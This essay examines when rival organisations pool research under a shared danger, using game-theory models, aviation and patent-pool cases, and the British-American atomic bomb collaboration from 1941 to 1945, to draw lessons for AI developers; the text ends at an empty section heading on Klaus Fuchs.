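# When Rivals Pool Research Under Shared Danger: Historical Cases and What They Mean for AI Developers

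## What does it mean for rivals to pool research, and when does danger make them do it?

Research pooling means that competing organisations share staff, knowledge, data, patents or facilities. Most do so for commercial reasons, such as saving money or settling a patent fight. Some have done so under a shared danger, meaning a harm that would fall on all the rivals, whichever of them caused it or failed to prevent it. In wars and pandemics, the danger came from outside, from an enemy's weapons or a virus. In civil aviation and nuclear power, it comes from the industry itself, since one operator's accident can frighten the customers and regulators of all the others. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now face a similar choice about whether to pool research.

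Rivals that pool research can still compete. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies can agree not to undercut one another on safety while still competing in research. Management scholars call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

### Degrees of pooling

The lightest degree of pooling is sharing safety data. American airlines contribute proprietary safety records to a programme that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, started with the industry. The MITRE Corporation safeguards the records in a form that does not identify the airline. A patent pool goes further. The US patent office defines it as an agreement between two or more patent owners to license patents to one another or to third parties (quoted in the Japan Patent Office's *Patent Pools*, 2009). American aircraft makers set one up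 in July 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War. It soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper on the pool's politics.

Patents are public, so a patent pool provides permission more than knowledge. Rivals who exchange reports share unpublished findings. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* recounts that Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, learned of British work on an atomic bomb from a British committee. In a joint laboratory, rivals' researchers work side by side, as a British group did with Americans at Los Alamos. When a company has a rival manufacture its product, the rival gains a working process. For example, Merck agreed in 2021 to make Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. A full merger pools everything, as when Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997,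 though that merger was commercial.

Deeper pooling is harder to undo. An airline can stop sending data next month, but a company that has let a rival's engineers work in its labs can't take back what they learned there.

### Joining midstream

In nearly all the important cases, the rivals joined after each already had its own staff, methods, secrets and sunk costs. Starting together is easier because there is less to give up and less to reconcile. Dennis notes that the people who built the first atomic bomb did not know how to build one when they began. They learned during the project, largely together.

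Rivals who join later have spent money on methods that the joint programme may drop, and some of their managers owe their standing to those methods. They are also seldom equally advanced, so the one ahead gives more than it gets. A fee or a larger share of the proceeds can resolve much of this. Money helps less with the two other obstacles, tacit knowledge and separate safety cultures, because no one can simply hand them over.

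Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry and cannot fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, the bomb would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Explicit knowledge, by their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can copy and send without going along themselves.

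Dennis gives several examples of how much this matters. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, yet builders elsewhere often could not make one without hiring a Berkeley student. The American weapons laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good bomb designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers. The designers at Livermore, a second weapons laboratory that the government opened in 1952, had all of Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests failed. One did not knock down the tower that held the device. The designers were also trying materials and techniques that Los Alamos had not used, so ambition may explain the failures as much as inexperience.

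Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably still succeed, but it will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The gap closes with time, as manufacturers build the skill into equipment that anyone can buy. For rivals in a hurry, though, delay is the main problem, and a company that sends its documents but doesn't send its people withholds much of what it knows. Some know-how also moves between rivals without any agreement. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have it.

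Safety culture means an organisation's shared habits about reporting, stopping and deciding when something may be dangerous. An international group of nuclear safety advisers introduced the term in 1986 in its review of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a later report by the same group, defines it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which gives nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention they deserve. The definition covers attitudes as well as structures, and the advisers insisted that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. They also expected every organisation to say that it already worked this way.

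That expectation is hard to meet in a midstream merger. Each side will arrive believing that its own habits are the sound ones, and comparing rulebooks may not reveal where the habits differ, for instance in how readily a junior engineer stops a test. The IAEA report also recommends clear reporting lines and few, simple interfaces between units, but two organisations that join their work usually begin by adding interfaces.

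### How much danger is enough?

A simple game shows why rivals may not share research even when they all acknowledge a danger. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 20, and a disaster would cost each of them D. If both share their research, or neither does, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 10 on average. If only one shares, it helps its competitor, so its own chance falls to a quarter, worth 5, and the competitor's rises to three quarters, worth 15. Sharing also lowers the probability of disaster, from 20 per cent if neither shares to 15 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if both do.

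| What happens | Payoff to a rival | At D = 40 | At D = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 10 − 0.1D | 6 | −2 |
| It shares alone | 5 − 0.15D | −1 | −13 |
| It withholds while the other shares | 15 − 0.15D | 9 | −3 |
| Neither shares | 10 − 0.2D | 2 | −14 |

When D = 40, a rival gets 6 by sharing and 9 by withholding if its competitor shares. If its competitor withholds, the rival gets −1 by sharing and 2 by withholding. Withholding is better in both cases, so both rivals withhold and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that label to AI developers in 2026.

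Whatever the competitor does, sharing lowers a rival's expected prize by 5 and its expected loss from disaster by 0.05D. Each rival therefore does better to share when D is above 100, as in the case where D = 120. But the two together gain from sharing at any D above zero, because sharing only moves the prize between them while it reduces the danger for both. When D is between zero and 100, neither rival shares, even though they would gain overall if they did.

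Each rival decides whether to share based on how much danger it believes there is. Suppose one puts D at 120 and its competitor puts it at 40. The first shares its research while the second withholds, which gives the second three chances in four of winning. Askell and colleagues make the related point that cautious companies have less reason to cooperate when they expect less cautious ones to take advantage.

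The cut-off also depends on what the rivals would share. If a rival that shared alone reduced its chance of the prize only from 50 to 45 per cent, and the effect on the danger were the same, its expected loss would be 1 instead of 5, and each rival would share at any D above 20. This is a reason to expect rivals to share accident data well before they share a laboratory.

Trust doesn't matter in this game, because each rival's best choice is the same whatever the other does. That result depends on these particular payoffs. Trust would matter if sharing reduced the danger only if both rivals did it, perhaps because each held half of a remedy. Neither would then want to share alone, however large D was. Askell and colleagues give the general rule that a company should cooperate when, given the probability p that the other will cooperate, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from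 defecting. Here that means p must exceed 50/D, which is one half at D = 100 and one quarter at D = 200.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar middle ground in a much fuller model, though they study restraint rather than pooling. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and the firms' top speed of one. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two strategies the paper compares, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Two firms with equal capabilities do at least as well by both keeping pace with safety research as by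 both racing once the hazard from racing reaches (1 − g)(α − β), where α − β is the rate at which equal progress raises both firms' profits. If g is one half and equal progress at top speed would raise profits by 10 per cent a year, that threshold is about 5 per cent a year. Even above it, both firms may keep racing because each expects the other to.

Laboratory experiments give limited support to the emphasis on belief. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave each member of six-person groups $40 and ten rounds in which to pay into a common fund. If the fund fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Ninety per cent of groups raised $120 when players knew that was the threshold, but 30 per cent did when players knew only that it lay between zero and $240. When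 a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, the figure was 70 per cent, although with ten groups in each condition the improvement was not statistically significant.

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) describes a related game played by 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines. The risk of disaster raised contributions by 27 per cent, but groups had given enough in only 58 per cent of the random checks. Some players matched what others gave, while others free-rode. Raising the chance of a check in each round from 10 to 40 per cent made no significant difference. None of these players were competing with each other for a prize, so the experiments probably overstate how much real competitors would cooperate.

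The worked game leaves out at least three things that matter in practice. One is verification, since a real company can hand over its second-best work and claim it is sharing its best. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

Outsiders are also missing, even though a third competitor that shares nothing may still cause the disaster or win the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, has the same gap because it assumes two evenly matched players and leaves larger races to future research.

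A rival with a comfortable lead has less reason to share its research. If it starts with a three-quarters chance of winning and full sharing would make the race even, its expected prize falls by 5, so it gains from mutual sharing only when D is above 50. The follower gains at any D. A wide lead may still have some benefit, since Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to have the most trouble cooperating on safety.

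### The cases people remember

People who argue for pooling tend to cite the atomic bomb and penicillin because those efforts worked. Failed offers leave much less evidence. In September 1963, President Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. The Soviet leadership never took up the offer, and Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) reports that some historians think Khrushchev saw it as a ploy to open up Soviet society.

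Some pooling did happen and may have made matters worse. The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust pollution. Time's *Autos* reported that the Justice Department sued them in 1969 for cooperating to hold such devices back, alleging that they could have fitted one device a year earlier but agreed to wait. The case ended in a consent agreement that, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), barred the four big companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls.

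Accounts of successful pools also need checking. In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue that patent owners were not blocking production before the 1917 aircraft pool, although this is the usual explanation for why the government stepped in.

Studies that do not start from famous successes are less encouraging. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2009) examined the first American patent pool, which sewing-machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877. Innovation, measured partly in stitches per minute, slowed when the pool began and picked up again only after it dissolved. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2016) examined 20 industries in the 1930s, when the government briefly tolerated such pools, and estimated that each additional patent in a pool was associated with a 14 per cent fall in patenting.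 These were commercial pools that faced no impending disaster, and patent pools do not transfer staff, so the results do not apply directly to wartime laboratories, but they make it unsafe to assume that pooling speeds up research.

Four questions help compare the cases on equal terms: what the rivals shared, what they held back, who enforced the arrangement, and how it ended. The last question is easy to neglect when the joint work succeeds. For example, British scientists helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, but in 1946 an American law cut Britain off from American atomic research.

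## Why did it take Britain and the United States nearly two years to join their bomb projects?

President Roosevelt proposed to Winston Churchill on 11 October 1941 that their countries work together on an atomic bomb. They did not sign an agreement until 19 August 1943, although both governments feared throughout those 22 months that Germany would get the bomb first. Britain held back at the start, when it was ahead, and the United States held back later, when it no longer thought it needed British help.

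### Britain's early lead

British work became serious in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The government then set up a group of scientists, soon known as the MAUD Committee, which commissioned research at several universities and at the chemical company ICI. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, an account drawn from the British official history, a British delegation described this programme in Washington that autumn and found the American one similar but less urgent.

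The committee reported in July 1941. It concluded that a uranium bomb was practical, would probably be decisive and could be ready by the end of 1943, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill decided to go ahead before the official recommendations reached him. Sir John Anderson, a senior minister, took charge of policy, and Wallace Akers of ICI ran the work under the cover name Tube Alloys.

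Britain led in analysis more than in the capacity to build a bomb. Before the MAUD Committee reported, it was already discussing whether to move the main development work to America, because Britain could not easily afford it. Its members also did not know that researchers at Berkeley had been working on plutonium, a second possible explosive, which a reactor can make from uranium. Britain also shared its analysis, its main asset, early. An American review committee had copies of the MAUD reports when it reached much the same conclusions in November 1941, and Roosevelt then ordered an all-out programme before Britain had set any terms for a joint project.

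### The offer of October 1941

In his letter, which began "Dear Winston", Roosevelt proposed that the two men "correspond or converse" about the MAUD Committee's subject, and suggested that they might coordinate any larger efforts or even conduct them jointly. Villa, in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, a study based on American, British and Canadian archives, reports that the scientist who carried the letter went further and offered American money for research and development. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's research chief, noted after talking with the president that month that both thought it best to do the job jointly in Canada. The United States was still neutral, and it could work with a country at war more easily in Canada than at home.

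Accounts differ on how Churchill answered Roosevelt's letter. The International Churchill Society says he agreed in December 1941. Villa compared the two leaders' files and found that the letter never received a direct reply. Both could be right, since Britain would not take up the joint project but was willing to exchange information, and that exchange continued until mid-1942.

Villa, following the official historian Margaret Gowing, attributes the British refusal mainly to reluctance to share such a powerful weapon. British officials also thought the Americans politically unreliable and condescended to Roosevelt's envoy. They hoped to use American industry without giving up control. In August 1941 a British scientific panel had discussed building plants in Canada from components made in the United States. The Americans guessed the motive from a draft of the MAUD report, which gave the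 reasons for British hesitation.

Churchill's later account leaves all this out. In *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*, which the British government issued in August 1945, he described Roosevelt's letter and continued, "Accordingly, all British and American efforts were joined".

### The American project outgrows the British one

By April 1942 the Americans had concluded that Britain had turned them down, and they prepared to go ahead alone. Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in mid-1942 to share fully, but according to the International Churchill Society, nobody wrote the agreement down.

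Anderson then advised Churchill to seek a fully joint project. In Villa's reading, the proposal Anderson sent the Americans on 5 August was different. It suggested that the British effort was collapsing, yet it asked for a full partner's share in controlling the American project, apparently at American expense. The US Army was taking over the American project around this time, and General Leslie Groves became its head in September. Bush evaded most of Anderson's proposals, though he welcomed a plan for a British group to work in Canada.

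*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942), which Bush wrote for the committee in charge of the American project, shows the project's scale by the end of the year. The army was acquiring sites in Tennessee and New Mexico. The committee planned to pursue three ways of making the explosive at the same time and estimated the total cost at about $400 million. Between June and December, it had raised its estimate of the material needed for an efficient bomb from 5 to 10 kilograms to 25 kilograms, which meant larger and more expensive plants. Britain had told the Americans that it did not intend to build any such plant during the war.

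### The American case against full exchange

James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, set out the argument for sharing less with Britain in a letter to Bush on 14 December 1942. Much of his wording reappeared in the committee's report the next day. Conant assumed that allies share military secrets only to win the war they are both fighting. Since Britain would not be manufacturing the explosive, knowing how to do so could not help it in that war. Britain could help the Americans a little, because its scientists had gone a long way with gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through fine barriers, and knew more than the Americans about heavy water, a rare form of water useful in reactors. But the committee judged that losing this help would not seriously delay the American plants, and that less exchange would make secrets easier to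 keep.

The committee also decided that stopping would not be unfair. The basic ideas were common to both countries, and the committee could not tell which side had borrowed more on diffusion. It considered plutonium an American invention, if it was any one country's.

Bush and Conant also suspected that Britain wanted the information for scientific and commercial advantage after the war, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*. This worry does not appear in the letter. Akers, who kept pressing the British case, came from a chemical company, which probably added to their suspicion. They were partly right. Villa finds that by the summer of 1943 Churchill considered a postwar British bomb an absolute priority. Groves needed less persuading than either Bush or Conant, and his biographer Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article,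 attributes this partly to a deep dislike of the British.

Bush's committee considered three plans: stopping all exchange, exchanging everything, including staff, and giving each side only information that it could use at once. It recommended the third. Under this plan, the British diffusion team and the American firms designing the diffusion plant would still exchange information without restriction. On plutonium and heavy water, the two sides would share scientific results but not plant designs. They would share nothing about the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, on which Britain was doing no work, or about the design of the bomb itself.

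Roosevelt agreed that month to limit exchange to what Britain could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Quebec Agreement*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The same committee thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, so the Americans had reason to hurry. But the shared danger was a reason to share research only if sharing would save much time, and they did not believe it would.

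### The breakdown of 1943

The British learned of the new policy in January 1943. Its effects were worst in Montreal, where Britain and Canada were setting up a joint laboratory around a heavy-water team that had moved from England under the physicist Hans Halban. Britain's stock of heavy water, about 180 kilograms, was barely enough for preliminary experiments. The next source would be a plant at Trail in British Columbia, for which the United States was paying $2.8 million. Under the American plan, the Montreal laboratory could have some of Trail's first output if it gave American engineers all its results, but it would not receive the designs of American reactors.

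Anderson retaliated by stopping Montreal scientists from exchanging information when they visited the United States. C. J. Mackenzie, who ran Canada's side of the work, had allowed these exchanges to continue. His laboratory was now short of both materials and information. In March he wrote to Conant that he hoped every day for a settlement "so that we could get on with the work". He got some materials released, and Bush persuaded a rather shocked American committee to let Montreal have all of Trail's first year's production. By 1 May, however, Mackenzie and his minister, C. D. Howe, had agreed to tell Anderson that Canada would not carry on with the laboratory unless Britain and the United States came to terms.

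British officials had two main replies to the American case. First, they said the exchange had become one-sided. In a telegram of 16 February to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), Churchill complained that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". Second, they said the Americans were asking for too much trust. As Villa describes Bush's terms, British scientists would hand over everything they had, and the Americans would then decide what it was worth and what to give in return. British officials knew how little such a promise of fairness might mean, because they had obtained the Free French scientists' assets on the same terms.

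Britain also considered building a bomb alone, but officials concluded that a separate programme could not produce anything in time to affect the war in Europe. Britain therefore had to rely on Churchill's influence with Roosevelt.

The appeal moved slowly. The US State Department's *List of papers* records four messages from Churchill to Hopkins between 16 February and 20 March. On 15 April Hopkins promised the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, a full telegram the following Monday. *The President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)* (1943) notes that no such message was found and that Hopkins presumably never sent it. Hopkins and Bush discussed the matter with Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, in Washington on 25 May. Roosevelt apparently did not learn what they had said until Bush told him on 24 June, according to an editors' note on Bush's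 memorandum, *Hopkins–Bush–Cherwell meeting, 3:30 p.m* (1943). Neglect, as well as disagreement, therefore contributed to the delay.

### How the two sides settled

By the middle of 1943 Churchill had persuaded Roosevelt to cooperate fully. Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, met Churchill in London that July. They cleared up several misunderstandings and agreed that the British should draft terms. Anderson then went to Washington to negotiate how the two countries would exchange information.

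Canada put pressure on both sides. In May Mackenzie told Anderson that Howe would not support a team to compete with the Americans. On 28 July Howe ordered Canada's main uranium company to deliver its ore only as Mackenzie directed, regardless of its American contracts. But this order gave Canada only limited leverage. By Villa's figures, Canada had produced 690 tons of uranium ore before December 1943, compared with 6,500 tons from the Belgian Congo and 2,000 from Colorado, and a complete stop would have cut the American supply by no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

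Villa thinks the decisive bargain was mainly about the invasion of France. The officials Bush consulted wanted the invasion and resented Churchill's evasions about it. Villa says Churchill accepted the American timing for Normandy and gave up some commercial rights in atomic energy, and in return Roosevelt gave Britain and Canada a junior partnership. The dates make a simple swap hard to prove. The State Department's list shows that British and American military chiefs had already set a target date of 1 May 1944 for the invasion when they met in Washington in May, before the atomic dispute was settled. But Churchill could have kept resisting that date, so Roosevelt may still have had reason to offer him something for his cooperation.

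### The Quebec Agreement, clause by clause

The two leaders signed the agreement in secret during a conference at Quebec. The preamble, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), states that the bomb is vital to "our common safety" and that the two countries may finish it sooner if they pool "all available British and American brains and resources". It adds that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the United States is bearing far more of the expense.

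The two countries promised in the first clause never to use the bomb against each other, and in the second not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The second clause gave Britain a formal veto over a weapon that the Americans were largely paying for. Britain did not use the veto, and in 1945 its officials discussed mainly the proper form for giving consent. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, calls the process uneventful.

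The third clause barred each country from giving information about the project to third parties unless both agreed.

The fourth clause addressed American suspicions about trade. Because the United States carried the burden of production, its president would set the terms on which the two countries dealt with any industrial or commercial advantages after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest in those advantages beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". The clause set no method for calculating a fair share and gave Britain no right of appeal, so Britain's commercial share depended on the judgement of whoever was president.

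The fifth clause set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington to run the collaboration. Its members were three Americans (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two Britons and one Canadian, Howe, although Canada did not sign the agreement. The committee was to agree a programme of work for the two countries, keep the project under review, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about what the agreement meant. It remained subject to the control of the governments, and the agreement had no rule for breaking a deadlock. Bush and Conant had argued hardest for restricting the exchange that the committee now supervised.

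The same clause set three rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could share everything. Researchers could share fully with those "engaged in the same sections of the field". For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the two sides would make "ad hoc arrangements" where needed to finish the bomb as early as possible, subject to the committee's approval.

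Much of the plan of December 1942 survived in these rules, as a comparison shows.

| Subject | American plan, December 1942 | Quebec Agreement, August 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Only what the recipient could use at once | Full exchange between people working on the same part |
| Large plants | Full exchange on diffusion, no designs for plutonium or heavy-water plants | Case by case, with the committee's approval |
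| Bomb design | No exchange | No special restriction |
| Use of the bomb | Not covered | Each country needs the other's consent |
| Commercial use after the war | Left for the president to decide later | On terms that the US president specifies |

Britain gained most in bomb design. Scientists from the two countries could share research if they were working on the same part of the problem, and the British could qualify by joining American groups, as some soon did at Los Alamos. The rule on plants let Groves refuse to share, and Norris argues that its wording was just what he needed to withhold engineering knowledge. Wellerstein notes that the Americans kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, the site of the plutonium reactors, and more or less excluded the Canadians from American information.

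Signing the agreement did not by itself restart the exchange. Four days later, on 23 August, Bush was still asking Roosevelt for instructions, in a memorandum reproduced in TimeGhost's *America at war! (1941--)*. The agreement had no end date and, apart from the commercial clause, no plan for peacetime. These omissions mattered a good deal after the war, when the Americans ended the collaboration.

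### Did delay weaken Britain's hand?

People often conclude from this story that the weaker partner should settle early because its bargaining power falls with time, and much of the evidence fits. In 1941 the Americans offered to pay for a joint project. Fourteen months later, Bush's committee thought that ending all exchange would do only slight harm. When the two sides resumed work in 1943, the British learned that the estimated cost of the American project had passed $1 billion. Britain was spending about half a million pounds (roughly $2 million) that year. Chadwick, the senior British scientist on the project, concluded that Britain should drop the idea of a wartime programme at home and help the Americans with theirs.

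But Britain got better terms in August 1943 than the Americans had offered in January, even though its technical contribution had become less important by then. It got them through Churchill's access to Roosevelt and the two countries' wider dealings as allies. A weaker partner without such connections would probably have had to choose between the January terms and no agreement.

Britain might not have kept an equal share even if it had accepted Roosevelt's offer in 1941. The offer did not settle who would control the work, and the Americans would still have had to build most of the plants. Influence can also shift within a joint project. In October 1944, after talking to Anderson, Australia's representative in London cabled home that the joint work in America had "increasingly passed under American direction" (Bruce, 1944, *Bruce to Prime Minister's Department*). An early agreement would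 have protected Britain only if its terms had held after the Americans began to pay for nearly everything.

Delay hurt Britain because the American project was growing much faster than its own, and because Britain had already handed over the MAUD reports. If the two projects had grown at the same pace, waiting might have done Britain little harm.

The Americans may also have underestimated what the British could contribute. Groves later acknowledged that the British had contributed substantially but maintained that the United States could have managed without them. Wellerstein thinks Conant was wrong to expect so little from the British, given what their scientists went on to do at Los Alamos. In December 1942 Bush's committee had mostly compared British projects, such as the diffusion plant and the heavy-water experiments, with American ones. Apart from Halban's group, it said little about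 the value of the British scientists, who could move to wherever they were most needed.

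## What became of the staff and secrets in the joined bomb project?

After the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, James Chadwick, head of what became the British Mission, set out to help the Americans mainly by sending them people. By the end of the year, he, Rudolf Peierls and Mark Oliphant had moved to the United States. Their colleagues went to New York, Berkeley and Los Alamos, while a British and Canadian laboratory continued work in Montreal.

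### Where the British went

The New York group had the hardest time. Wallace Akers brought fifteen specialists there in December 1943 to review the American plans for gaseous diffusion, the method Britain knew best. During the year without full exchange, the American companies had committed to tight schedules, so they could no longer adopt British proposals that required major changes. The visitors helped Groves choose between two designs for the barrier central to the process. But they predicted the plant would not reach full production before the end of 1946, while the Americans were planning for the middle of 1945. The forecast offended their hosts, and most of the group went home in January 1944. The plant was producing enriched uranium by June 1945.

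A few of the British scientists, including Peierls and a younger theorist, Klaus Fuchs, stayed on in New York for some months. Britain's most tangible help with diffusion was nickel powder for the barriers. The only factory that made it was in Wales, and the British government paid for about 5,000 tons.

At Berkeley, Oliphant joined Ernest Lawrence's work on the electromagnetic method, which uses magnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. Oliphant had his own design, but the Americans had already settled on theirs, so the British worked on that one. The British team soon grew to about 35, and Fakley describes them as completely integrated into Lawrence's group. Oliphant ran the laboratory when Lawrence was away. The Americans had planned in December 1942 to tell Britain nothing about this method, but the British now had full access to it, including the production plant in Tennessee.

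By Fakley's count, 19 British scientists went to Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed. Other historians give figures of up to about 30, probably because some count consultants and short-term visitors. Groves at first wanted the British to work as a separate unit, with Chadwick assigning their tasks, but the laboratory placed them in its existing groups. Six became heads of groups that included Americans.

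Montreal remained a separate laboratory. In 1944 Groves agreed to supply heavy water for a reactor that Britain and Canada would build at Chalk River, Ontario, at their own expense. The Montreal scientists could see data from two American research reactors, but not from the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Their first small reactor started up on 5 September 1945, three days after Japan formally surrendered.

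### What stayed closed

Groves compartmentalised the whole project, giving each person only the secrets their own task required. Britain had protected its radar research in a similar way. The rule applied to Americans too, but it shut the British out of whole subjects. The closed areas included Hanford and the Los Alamos groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

A British scientist who joined an American group therefore learned that group's secrets but few others. The laboratory assigned Anthony French, a young physicist, to early work on the hydrogen bomb, and he later recalled that he had nothing to do with the atomic bomb after he arrived.

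Secrecy also slowed the work. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a history of computing at Los Alamos, recounts that IBM could not send a crew to install the calculating machines the laboratory had ordered. The laboratory had to ask the army for an IBM technician who had already been drafted, and the machines arrived before he did.

The closed subjects were the ones a country would most need to make plutonium after the war. Excluding Britain from them therefore protected the American lead as well as the secret, which fits the suspicions Bush and Conant had held since 1942 about British postwar plans.

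### The British contribution to implosion

The British knowledge that Los Alamos most wanted was about conventional explosives. A plutonium bomb works by implosion. Explosives around a ball of plutonium go off together and must squeeze it almost perfectly evenly until a chain reaction can run away. The laboratory had many nuclear physicists but few people who understood how shock waves move through dense material. British scientists had learned about this from wartime work on bombs and anti-tank weapons. The *Foreword* (2021) to a collection of papers on wartime Los Alamos names shock physics as the expertise that Robert Oppenheimer, the director, and Hans Bethe, the head of theory, particularly sought from the British.

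Implosion became urgent in the summer of 1944. The project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the following summer, but enough plutonium for several.

Peierls arrived at Los Alamos in February 1944 and took over the group working on the theory of implosion. He had studied blast waves in air, and the theoretical division adopted the method he suggested for calculating how the shock would travel. Tony Skyrme, another member of the Mission, helped him, John von Neumann and Robert Richtmyer improve it. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) quotes Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor, who wrote that the Mission had supplied "the major portion of experience" in this field. Peierls was also a joint author of the patent on the design that the laboratory used in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

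James Tuck worked on the explosives. An explosion spreads outwards from where it starts, so setting off the explosive at many points around a sphere produces bulging waves that would squeeze the plutonium unevenly. Explosive lenses reshape these waves into a single one that closes in on the centre, much as a glass lens focuses light. Tuck had studied shaped charges, which concentrate an explosion on a small area of armour. Fakley credits him with suggesting the lenses, and *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) describes a patent on the design that he shared with Bethe. Others also helped develop the idea, and British research on shaped charges influenced American work on implosion before the lenses took their final form.

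Otto Frisch led the group that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction. In its riskiest experiment, known as the Dragon, the group dropped a piece of enriched uranium through a gap in a larger assembly, so that together they could sustain a chain reaction for only a fraction of a second. In *Crucial?*, a study of the British contribution, Lee (2022) argues that this work made it unnecessary to test the uranium bomb before using it.

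Geoffrey Taylor, a consultant, was an expert on what happens when a light material pushes against a heavier one. The boundary between them tends to break up, which could ruin an implosion. Chadwick told London that anything short of kidnapping would be justified to get Taylor to Los Alamos.

William Penney calculated the height at which the bombs should explode to do the most damage. He was also the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of Japanese cities to attack.

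Fakley adds that the British gave a closed community second opinions from people it respected. No American planner had listed that benefit in 1942.

### Would the bomb have come later without them?

The official American history called the British technical and engineering contribution "practically nil", according to Lee. In August 1945 Groves thanked the Mission for its "great contributions", but in his memoirs, published in the early 1960s, he called the British merely helpful. Lee thinks the wish for national credit influenced how people on both sides told the story.

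Bethe was far more generous than Groves about the British contribution. In a statement reproduced in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *British Mission*, he called the Mission "absolutely essential" to his division's work and thought the final weapon might well have been less efficient without it. Both men may have been right about what they saw. Bethe's small division was short of the skills the British had, but a few dozen British scientists made little difference to most of the industrial project Groves ran, which employed close to 75,000 people at its Tennessee site alone.

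Nobody has a good measure of the time saved. Lee concludes that the United States would have had a bomb before Germany even without British help, but questions whether one would have been ready in August 1945. The time saved probably differs for the two bombs. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not use implosion, and the supply of enriched uranium largely determined when it would be ready. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki depended on implosion, the work to which the British had contributed most. Bruno Rossi, a physicist at Los Alamos, later said that it could not have exploded that August without Tuck. If he was right, the Mission saved some weeks or months on the plutonium bomb. Nothing suggests that it saved years, since von Neumann and others were working on the same problems.

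Britain may have saved the Americans more time by sharing its findings in 1941 than by sending staff later. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had received the MAUD reports and locked them away. Oliphant flew to the United States that August, found that the committee's members had not seen the reports, and described the contents to them and to Lawrence. Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist on the American side, joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first. Even Groves thought that without Britain's active interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Sharing its conclusion got a slow programme moving, and Britain gave up much less by doing that than by sending its scientists.

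Germany surrendered in May 1945, before either bomb was ready, so the time saved did not affect the danger that had brought the two countries together.

### Klaus Fuchs

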